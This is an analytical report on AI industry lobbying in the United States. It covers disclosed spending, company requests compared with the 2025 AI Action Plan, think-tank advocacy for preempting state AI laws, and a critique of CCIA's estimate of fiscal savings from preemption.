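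Companies can report their lobbying spending using the definition of lobbying in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or one from the tax code, as Nvidia does. The tax definition also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public, so Nvidia's figure may include costs that the other two leave out.

Some spending is missing from these totals. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on how to present its technology in Washington. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees. A White House policy may increase this kind of undisclosed work. Under Trump's new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, staff need legal approval to meet registered lobbyists on White House grounds. Lobbyists told Barnes and Gangitano (*K Street’s big eyeroll to Stephen Miller*) that meetings would move to clubs and restaurants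 and that unregistered consultants would gain an advantage. If they are right, reported spending could fall without the industry losing any access.

### How large the lobby is

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 the previous quarter. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 lobbyists and Meta had 86. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, found that OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024.

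These numbers don't represent full-time jobs. A partner at a lobbying firm who works five hours for Nvidia in a quarter and spends one of them lobbying meets the 20 per cent threshold, and can qualify as an Nvidia lobbyist after a second contact with officials. At least 31 of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented two or more of the six companies.

The number of organisations that lobbied on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets data quoted by Longterm Wiki. It seems to have levelled off after that. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that the Financial Times found just over 500 in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier and almost double the number in early 2023. Lobbying on AI therefore spread fastest while Biden was still president.

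Many of these organisations don't make AI. In 2023 they included Coca-Cola, Nike and the major American sports leagues. AARP, which represents older Americans, lobbied about age discrimination by AI hiring tools, a cause the AI industry is unlikely to fund.

The six companies spent about $18.7 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, by Issue One's count, close to the $19.68 million The Next Web reported for the eight largest American defence contractors. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for most of the AI total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $4.42 million, slightly more than the $4.18 million spent by Lockheed Martin alone.

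The sums spent on lobbying are tiny compared with what is at stake. OpenAI spent $3.75 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, while seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the company's expected value by three parts in a million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump, more than the company has ever reported spending on lobbyists.

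### What the companies lobbied on

Companies describe some of their lobbying subjects very broadly. In its first-quarter report to the U.S. Senate (2026), Anthropic described one subject as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Reliability, Infrastructure and National Security". Other descriptions name individual bills.

| Company and quarter | Some of the subjects it reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | Defence procurement, supply chain risk, "acceptable use policy", export controls, energy permits |
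| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act; chip exports in the AI Overwatch Act; the Ratepayer Protection Act, on data centres' electricity costs |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust protection for companies that share information |
| Nvidia, Q3 2026 | Export controls, 6G networks, quantum computing, competition policy, responsible AI design |
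| Meta, Q2 2026 | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Q1 2026 | AI in education, tax, digital trade, software patents, copyright |

Several of these subjects have little to do with whether advanced AI should face binding safety rules. Procurement concerns who wins government contracts and on what terms. Export controls are binding rules, but they apply to what companies may sell abroad. Data centre permits and electricity bills concern the buildings that house the computers. Lobbying on data centres also grew quickly. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $420,000 a year later.

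The table doesn't list preemption by name, but a company could lobby on it under a broader heading. In the last quarter of 2025, when Trump signed his order against state AI laws, Meta lobbied on bills about AI regulation, chip exports and children's safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). "AI regulation" could cover a bill to override state laws, a bill to protect them, or both.

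The law doesn't require a company to report which side it took on a bill. Anthropic listed the Kids Online Safety Act in its third-quarter report. Issue One accuses Meta of working behind the scenes on the same bill to add wording that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. A company could make the same entry whether it wanted to strengthen the bill or gut it. Companies name the chambers and agencies they contacted but not the officials they met, so the reports are also little help in tracing a change in a bill's wording to a particular meeting.

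No one can reliably divide a company's quarterly lobbying total between bills. The website Congress.wiki splits each filing's total evenly between the issues listed, which would give the same amount to a bill that occupied five lobbyists for a month and to one that came up in a single phone call. If a company added a tenth minor bill to a list of nine, its apparent spending on each of the others would fall by a tenth, even if its work on them hadn't changed.

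### Whether the spending fits the retreat

The spending figures are mixed evidence that lobbying money drove the regulatory retreat. If it did, companies that oppose AI rules should have increased their spending before the main decisions.

In the year before Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $3.1 million on federal lobbying, a little over half of what they spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Their record spending came after the revocation, so it can't have brought about that first step in the retreat from AI regulation. Meta and Google had large lobbying operations in 2024, but their operations had been large for years, including in 2023, when the Biden administration issued the order.

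Republicans proposed the moratorium on state AI laws in the second quarter of 2025. Minkin says the big technology companies heavily backed it, but Meta spent $2.2 million less that quarter than in the first, when it was preparing for an antitrust trial. Google's spending rose by about $200,000, and Anthropic's rose from $360,000 to $920,000. These totals are limited evidence against the companies' influence, because a company with dozens of lobbyists on its payroll can move them from antitrust to preemption without spending more.

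Lobbying spending tracks policy decisions more closely at the end of 2025. Lobbying firms reported a record $37.2 million in AI-related income for the fourth quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier, and Meta's spending rose from $5.8 million to $6.5 million. Trump's order against state AI laws and the approval of Nvidia's H200 sales to China both came in December. But some of the firms' income came from companies with no interest in either decision, and some came from opponents of the AI industry.

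Anthropic's lobbying is the hardest to explain as simple opposition to regulation. The company increased its lobbying much faster than OpenAI, the other large developer that sells little besides AI, and accounted for 60 per cent of the two companies' federal lobbying spending in the first nine months of 2026. But it also asks for some binding rules. In Illinois, it backed a bill that would make developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, while OpenAI supported one that would limit developers' liability for disasters.

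Much of Anthropic's lobbying seems to have been about its own disputes with the government, so that 60 per cent should not be treated as money spent in favour of regulation. At the start of 2026 the company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, its models went offline, and it had to negotiate to restore access, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In both cases, at least some of the lobbying came after the government had acted.

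Meta has the largest lobbying budget and an interest in lighter AI rules, but AI could account for either a small or a large part of its current spending. The company also faces federal bills on children's safety and privacy, and it fought a federal antitrust case in 2025. These issues could explain a large budget on their own. Meta was already spending $5.1 million a quarter on lobbying in 2023, before the retreat from AI regulation began.

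Companies also lobby for government support. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that this was as much a goal of the lobbying as preventing regulation. Her comment appears in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

Some AI lobbying money supports regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and copyright holders spend heavily to seek stronger protection against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists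 more than Anthropic did. These groups are well funded on one issue, though, and may not care about reporting duties for frontier models. Groups concerned with extreme risks do lobby on such questions, but Issue One and POGO leave them out of their totals, and Bloomberg Government's total combines their payments with everyone else's.

Nvidia is the clearest case of higher lobbying spending followed by a favorable policy change. It wanted permission to sell advanced chips in China, and it won a large part of that after its lobbying budget grew from a small one in 2024 to millions of dollars. But its CEO, Jensen Huang, was also making the case to Trump in person, and those conversations may have mattered more than the work of its paid lobbyists.

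## Company requests compared with government policy

Lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not what it wanted. For one major policy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, many of the companies' requests are public and can be compared with what the government announced. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179 and gave his staff 180 days to produce it. The White House science office took comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April.

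The consultation favoured one kind of answer from the start, because officials had settled on the plan's aim before they read any comments. According to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped to run the consultation, the plan would set out how to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

### What the comments contained

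Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the comments closely. These came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations and 14 other bodies, including PepsiCo and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label each comment in the full set by type of author and by up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" (favouring speed and few rules) or "safety advocate".

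Most of the companies wanted American leadership and light regulation, and many wanted federal law to replace state law, but they disagreed on other points. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while IBM and Microsoft argued that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and favoured voluntary standards and documentation. The venture investors opposed regulation most strongly. True Ventures called mandatory impact assessments for algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic wanted the government to require some safety tests. Anthropic and Meta also took opposite sides on whether to restrict exports of model weights, so the government couldn't have granted every company's requests.

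The close reading is better evidence for these divisions than the automated sorting. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model assigned a comment the same worldview about 85 per cent of the time, but two models can make the same mistake. The researchers told Gemini to label any comment that emphasised American leadership in a global contest "national security hawk", so the label would apply even to a company that mentioned China only to argue for faster permits. Their "civil society" group of 9,318 comments combined private citizens with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan Chase.

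Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". The filter probably removed some of the bluntest opposition, but plenty remained. Another 463 comments received only one worldview label. These mostly expressed deep distrust of AI and often described the use of creative work for training as theft.

*The People Have Spoken* came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it can't show which requests the government adopted. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other commenters were more concerned with its development. The plan's topics mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with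 security, policy and development.

That comparison looks at which subjects were discussed, and two commenters can raise the same subject for opposite reasons. A company that wants mandatory security tests uses much the same words as one that wants to prevent them, so a topic model may well group the two together. A plan for American dominance in AI would also have discussed development at length no matter who had commented.

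Officials also neglected individual commenters before Trump's return. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined a 2024 Biden administration consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what commenters told them.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

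OpenAI's letter, by its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed that developers voluntarily share information with the federal government and work with it on testing. In return, they would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states in 2025. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress can override state law, so the federal plan could not have granted the request for protection from state rules in full.

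The table compares some of OpenAI's requests with those of three other companies and two civil society groups. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of civil rights organisations. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on digital rights, and the source for its request is Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*. "Adopted" means the plan recommended the policy, whether or not an agency later carried it out.

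| Who asked | Request in March 2025 | The plan of July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Federal law or federal leadership in place of differing state rules | Pressure on states through federal funding; no preemption | Partly adopted |
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing through a single federal office | Commerce Department evaluates frontier models in partnership with developers | Adopted |
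| OpenAI | Faster environmental approval for AI infrastructure | New exemptions from environmental review for data centres | Adopted |
| OpenAI | Federal support for training on copyrighted work | No direct provision | Not adopted |
| OpenAI | Keep Biden's three tiers of countries for chip exports, with more countries in the top tier | No tiers, but a programme to promote AI exports to allies | Partly adopted |
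| Anthropic | Required tests if evidence shows critical national security risks | Evaluation with developers' cooperation; no requirement | Partly adopted |
| Anthropic | Stronger controls on chip exports | Stricter enforcement of the controls | Adopted in the plan |
| Anthropic | Export limits on certain model weights | No such limits; support for open-weight models | Refused |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build models | No licences or mandatory tests for developers | Adopted |
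| Meta | Support for open models | Support for open models, with release left to developers | Adopted |
| Leadership Conference | Legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments | No audits; federal risk guidance to lose its references to diversity policy | Refused |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Continued work on voluntary standards for AI risk | The standards agency keeps its role but must revise its guidance | Partly adopted |

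The companies got less than they wanted on state laws. The White House wrote in the plan that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but also that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. According to Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025), the budget office would work with agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award money, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether those rules interfere with its own duties. OpenAI hadn't asked for conditions on funding. Because the Senate had just rejected the moratorium, the executive branch had only indirect methods left.

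Copyright was a bigger disappointment for OpenAI, because the plan doesn't directly address it. Lehane had argued that AI training should count as fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers could use such material freely and American companies couldn't, he warned, "the race for AI is effectively over." As the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati points out, Trump took the developers' side in his launch speech, saying that a company couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book its AI had learned from. But the speech didn't change the law or bind the courts. The companies also had organised opponents. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* notes that newspapers and authors had sued over AI training, and that voice actors and artists had complained about the use of their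 work.

OpenAI and Anthropic each got only part of what they wanted on chip exports. OpenAI wanted to keep the framework of a Biden rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but with no limits for countries in the top tier. In May 2025, before the plan appeared, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the whole rule. The plan called for tighter enforcement of chip controls, as Anthropic wanted, but by December the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips in China.

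Requests for new binding duties on AI developers or users failed, regardless of who made them. Anthropic and the Leadership Conference, which have little in common, both wanted some compulsory checks, and neither got them. The successful requests mostly matched what the administration had already announced. Before the government published the comments, Tech Brew (2025) noted that the administration was already committed to sparing businesses burdensome requirements, and that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The officials' existing views explain this pattern more easily than the companies' spending does.

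The comparison covers too few requests to settle the matter. OpenAI's letter alone contains dozens of proposals, and the plan has more than 90 recommended actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. With lists that long, some items will match by chance. A fairer test would record every request before anyone looked at the plan, then compare the success of heavy and light spenders that made similar requests.

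The companies' reaction to the plan is not much help either. Arm, Box and the Business Roundtable praised it in statements that the White House collected and the American Presidency Project preserved. The White House press office had no reason to include complaints, and companies have a strong incentive to praise a president whose government regulates them and buys their products.

### Why a match proves little

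A small calculation shows why a match falls so far short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Suppose there are two possible explanations for a policy: either lobbying was decisive, or officials already agreed with the industry. Before looking at the policy, we think each is equally likely. If lobbying was decisive, the policy has a 0.8 probability of matching the company's request, since even successful lobbyists don't get everything. If officials already agreed, the probability is 0.7. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that lobbying was decisive, once we have seen a match:

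(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 ÷ 0.75 = 53 per cent

The match between company requests and government policy is only weak evidence that lobbying caused the policy. In 100 such cases, we would expect 40 matches because of lobbying and 35 because officials agreed with the companies, so the match raises the probability we give to lobbying from 50 per cent to 53.

A refused request is more informative than a granted one. In the same 100 cases, there would be 10 refusals where lobbying usually decides policy and 15 where officials follow their own views. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that lobbying usually decides policy from 50 per cent to 40, a change three times as large as the one from a granted request. Critics who list only the requests a company won leave out the more informative cases.

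Ten independent matches would raise the probability to 79 per cent. The matches in the Action Plan are weaker evidence because they are not independent. A single belief, such as Vance's dislike of regulation, could have produced most of them, and in the extreme case ten matches are no stronger evidence than one.

Companies can also choose their requests to suit the government. Lehane's letter opens with quotations from Trump's January order and from Vance's speech in Paris in February. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that several common themes in the industry's comments fitted the administration's existing position. If companies mostly request what officials already want, the probability of a match might be 0.9 even without any influence. The same calculation then gives 47 per cent, so the match is slight evidence against the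 lobbying explanation.

Stronger evidence that lobbying was decisive would be a reversal, in which officials publicly opposed a policy and then adopted it after a company lobbied them. If the probability of a reversal was 0.6 with decisive lobbying and 0.1 without it, observing one would raise the probability that lobbying was decisive from 50 to 86 per cent. None of the adopted requests in the table is a clear case of a reversal.

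Very specific matches can also suggest that a company shaped policy. OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan gives the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that task in similar terms. True Ventures proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, which the plan also recommends. But the government and the companies could both have taken these ideas from elsewhere, since banks and electricity companies already had information-sharing centres and security officials have long spoken of "malign influence".

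For ordinary regulations, researchers can compare a draft with the final text. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered 42.3 million comments on the work of 44 American agencies and used language models to link them to changes in the rules. Agencies took up the wording of 26 per cent of the comments linked to provisions they added, and 11 per cent of those linked to provisions they modified. The shares would be lower if they included comments that weren't linked to a change. The method can't be applied to the Action Plan, which had no public draft. Unlike agencies making rules, the White House also had no duty to answer the comments it received.

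### Investors in government posts

Trump's appointments make it hard to separate lobbying from prior agreement, which the calculation treats as separate explanations. His adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who had hosted a fundraiser for him in 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI policy, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and for the AI company Scale AI. Sacks and Kratsios signed the plan's introduction with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-presents, co-hosted the launch event.

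A former partner at Andreessen Horowitz may share the firm's view of state AI laws without anyone having lobbied him. The calculation counts him as an official who already agreed. But if the industry's donations or recommendations had helped him get the job, the industry would have influenced policy earlier, by affecting who was chosen. The policy and his beliefs would look the same in either case.

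To tell these apart, we would need to know whom Trump considered for the posts, who recommended the winners, and whether donors had pressed for them. Even a donor's recommendation wouldn't settle the question, because Trump may have wanted advisers who disliked regulation and found them among investors. A government that needs people who understand AI will also find many of them in the industry. The plan's main staff drafter, Dean Ball, came from policy research, so the former investors weren't the only people who shaped it.

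The officials said that they were acting for the country's security and prosperity. In the plan's preface, Trump called technological dominance "a national security imperative". In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio said that winning the race was "non-negotiable", and Sacks said that the plan also had to put American workers at its centre and avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Their account deserves some weight, because Trump had made similar arguments in his order, and Vance in his speech, before the companies sent their comments. It doesn't rule out industry influence, since an investor can sincerely believe that a policy that benefits his former firm is also good for the country.

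### Influence through evidence

Companies might also influence officials through the information they supply. Legal scholars call it "information capture" when an industry gains control over decisions by sending regulators large amounts of complex technical material. AI regulation seems susceptible to this because developers know the most about their own models.

Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, after excluding more than 10,000 others as too short to contain much substance. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and those from trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses relied mainly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about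 eight times the rate of businesses.

Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made more than half of all such citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When companies cited themselves, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), but that figure comes from just 117 citations.

These results count against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with references. They tell us less about other versions, because a developer that describes tests of its own unreleased model may cite nothing and still give the government information that nobody else has. Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out volume, which is much of what the theory is about. If the paper used natural logarithms, its estimates imply that a comment twice as long has about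 2.4 times as many citations, so a company could close its whole citation gap with a university by writing twice as much.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so some of the industry's evidence reaches officials under an association's name, which further complicates the comparison. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may divide the work this way. They did not measure whether the citations changed any official's mind, and many of the consultations have not led to a regulation that could be used to test this.

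Companies can also fund research before anyone writes a comment. If a company funds a university study and the university cites it in a comment, this method would count the citation as the university's.

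## Think tanks, advocacy groups and the framing of regulation

A think tank first proposed the moratorium on state AI laws a year before House Republicans put it in a bill. The proposal's author had argued against early regulation of new technology since at least 2014, before OpenAI existed, so money from today's AI developers can't explain how he came to that view. Wealthy AI investors did pay for some of the later advocacy, partly through groups that don't have to name their donors.

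### From a think tank to a bill

In May 2024, just after Colorado passed its AI Act, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, wanted Congress to pause new federal and state AI rules while officials learned which problems needed them. The pause would have blocked any general AI regulator, licensing scheme or "open-ended algorithmic liability", and overridden state laws that interfered with a national market.

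Thierer did not say how many years the moratorium should last. He would have left fields such as education, insurance and law enforcement to the states, and existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still have applied to AI. One of his precedents was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restricted state and local taxes on internet access and online trade. Congress first passed that ban for three years and made it permanent in 2016, so opponents could cite it as evidence that a "temporary" AI moratorium might also become permanent.

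Six days after R Street published the proposal, Thierer presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024). He mentioned that he had recently served on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce AI commission, and his footnotes cited a study by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. That September, an opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) used the 1998 law as a precedent for overriding state AI rules.

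In April 2025, Thierer made the case for a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). On 9 May, Frazier and Thierer warned in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in little more than four months. Within days, the same committee released the text of a ten-year moratorium.

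Thierer told a reporter that he had suggested the idea but had written none of the language before Congress, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The bill differed a lot from his proposal. It barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. It dropped his proposed limits on new federal rules, perhaps because Republicans now ran the agencies and had less to fear from them.

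Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, calls the House text much broader than Thierer's original proposal. Thierer had mainly addressed rules for AI developers, but most state AI laws restrict how people use the technology. New Hampshire and Alabama, for example, banned AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. Someone in Congress, or someone advising it, turned a limited pause into a ban on nearly all of these laws. If industry money affected the bill's wording, the evidence would be in how that change was made, and Thierer's account doesn't help because he didn't write the House text.

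Other groups soon repeated the argument. The American Enterprise Institute called the moratorium a pragmatic compromise. At a House hearing on 21 May, a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a "time out", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Americans for Tax Reform supported the rewritten Senate version in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce’s A.I. Moratorium*, and the Senate Commerce Committee collected endorsements for it in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had also backed the moratorium, according to Fortune (2025).

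These endorsements made the proposal look widely supported, but they weren't all independent judgements. The Consumer Choice Center cited Thierer, and many of the groups made the same few arguments about a "patchwork" of state laws and the race with China.

The argument against a patchwork of state AI laws has some merit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) accepts that federal preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler. But counting the bills introduced exaggerates the problem, since by July 2025 state legislators had enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced that year, about one in nine.

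The proposed moratorium on state AI laws made no progress under Biden, and Republicans took it up after they had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. This history fits the idea that advocates who persist succeed when political conditions become favorable. The 2024 election explains the timing better than any known donation. In January 2026, after the Senate defeated the moratorium, Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), again asked Congress to override state AI laws temporarily.

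### Who pays for the advocacy

Some of the best-documented funding for these groups comes from oil and gas. Charles Koch, who made his fortune in refining, pipelines and chemicals, created and funds Americans for Prosperity, according to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025). His foundation has given millions of dollars to the Mercatus Center, where Dean Ball worked before he helped draft the AI Action Plan. Ball later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, whose supporters include the Koch-backed Stand Together Trust.

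Koch's companies could profit from lighter AI rules, since one builds data centres and others sell the fuel that could power them. But the Koch network campaigned against regulation long before the AI boom, so its support for the moratorium may come as much from ideology as from any financial interest in AI.

It is harder to tell who funds the Abundance Institute. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, was one of the moratorium's most active defenders. He had worked at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, according to ICLE's *Neil Chilson*, and his biography for a House hearing, *About Neil* (2025), also mentions Stand Together. But a former employer of his isn't necessarily a donor to the institute.

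AI investors' backing is much more visible in the case of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the nonprofit's launch in October 2025. A month later, it announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

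Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in federal election records that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of that year, 5 per cent of the amount announced for the campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC, had raised at least $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president and his wife. It is not known whether any of these donors also gave directly to Build American AI. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million and was starting a campaign in support of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

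The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, previously ran the Digital First Project, which sent the government its own comment on the Action Plan. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that Digital First was a project of a nonprofit called American Resolve, not a separate legal entity. In 2022 American Resolve took in $505,000 from undisclosed donors and spent $266,405, three-quarters of it with Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm whose staff had set up the nonprofit. The firm's share rose to 86 per cent in 2023. The filings do not show who gave the money or which client's interests Digital First served when it commented on AI policy.

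Build American AI has also paid to spread the argument about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technology as a threat to Americans, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the suggested scripts included the message in scenes of cooking or looking after children. OpenAI and Palantir told WIRED that they hadn't funded the group.

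Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) describes a wider set of campaigns on X, in which more than 80 influencers were probably paid to share articles favourable to the industry, including some that defended chip sales to China. Only one of the posts it traced mentioned Build American AI, and Model Republic belongs to an advocacy group, the Midas Project, so its guesses about who paid for the other posts should be read with caution.

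The earliest influencer post The Insider cites dates from April 2026, so the influencer campaign doesn't explain why officials talked about a race with China in 2025. But Build American AI was already active when Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, so it could have affected that decision. Leamer was reportedly at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption in November, which suggests he had access, but we don't know what anyone discussed.

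TechNet, a technology trade association, promotes the benefits of AI through AI for America, a $25 million initiative. The America First Policy Institute (2025) committed $10 million over three years to a conservative AI strategy. Neither sum went only towards opposing regulation; the institute's programme, for example, also covers workforce development.

### How CCIA arrived at $600 billion

On 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, the trade association CCIA published an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. In May, during the debate on the moratorium, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated savings of up to $269 billion. The table compares CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) with its later *$600 Billion AI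 Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025).

| Step in the calculation | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on professional services over ten years | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption credited to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra economic output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
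| Share of output collected as federal revenue | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra federal revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

Most of the benefit Wagener estimates comes from higher productivity, and a smaller part from savings on contracts. He assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among federal contractors by 20 per cent and that each worker who uses AI becomes 15 per cent more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent gain, which on $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He offers no evidence for the 20 per cent figure.

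The multiplication also works only if an additional 20 per cent of all workers start using AI. If 40 per cent already use it and the number of users grows by a fifth, only another 8 per cent of workers start. Productivity then rises by 1.2 per cent, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. Even that figure assumes that contractors pass the whole gain on to the government through lower prices.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and its calculation has a more serious flaw. Wagener takes an estimate from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. He adds all of it to the official forecast and labels the result as output with federal preemption. But Penn Wharton's figure measures the effect of AI on the economy, not the effect of preemption. Crediting the whole gain to preemption assumes that AI will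 contribute nothing to growth for ten years if states keep their laws.

A sounder calculation would multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's benefits that state laws would otherwise prevent:

revenue from preemption = $561 billion × share of the gain lost to state laws

If state laws would reduce the country's gain by a tenth, preemption is worth $56 billion. If they would reduce it by a fiftieth, preemption is worth about $11 billion. CCIA doesn't estimate this share. Its table uses 100 per cent, although it claims only that "most" of the benefits would arrive after the ten-year period without preemption.

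Wagener calls his estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast was the lowest of the four he considered. Using that forecast makes the estimate cautious about AI's total effect on the economy, but not about how much of that effect depends on overriding state laws. He also counts no benefit from the laws themselves. His list of 131 new laws comes from the same database in which Lichfield found mostly limits on particular uses of AI, such as fake pornography. Such laws are unlikely to stop a consulting firm from using AI to write a report for the government.

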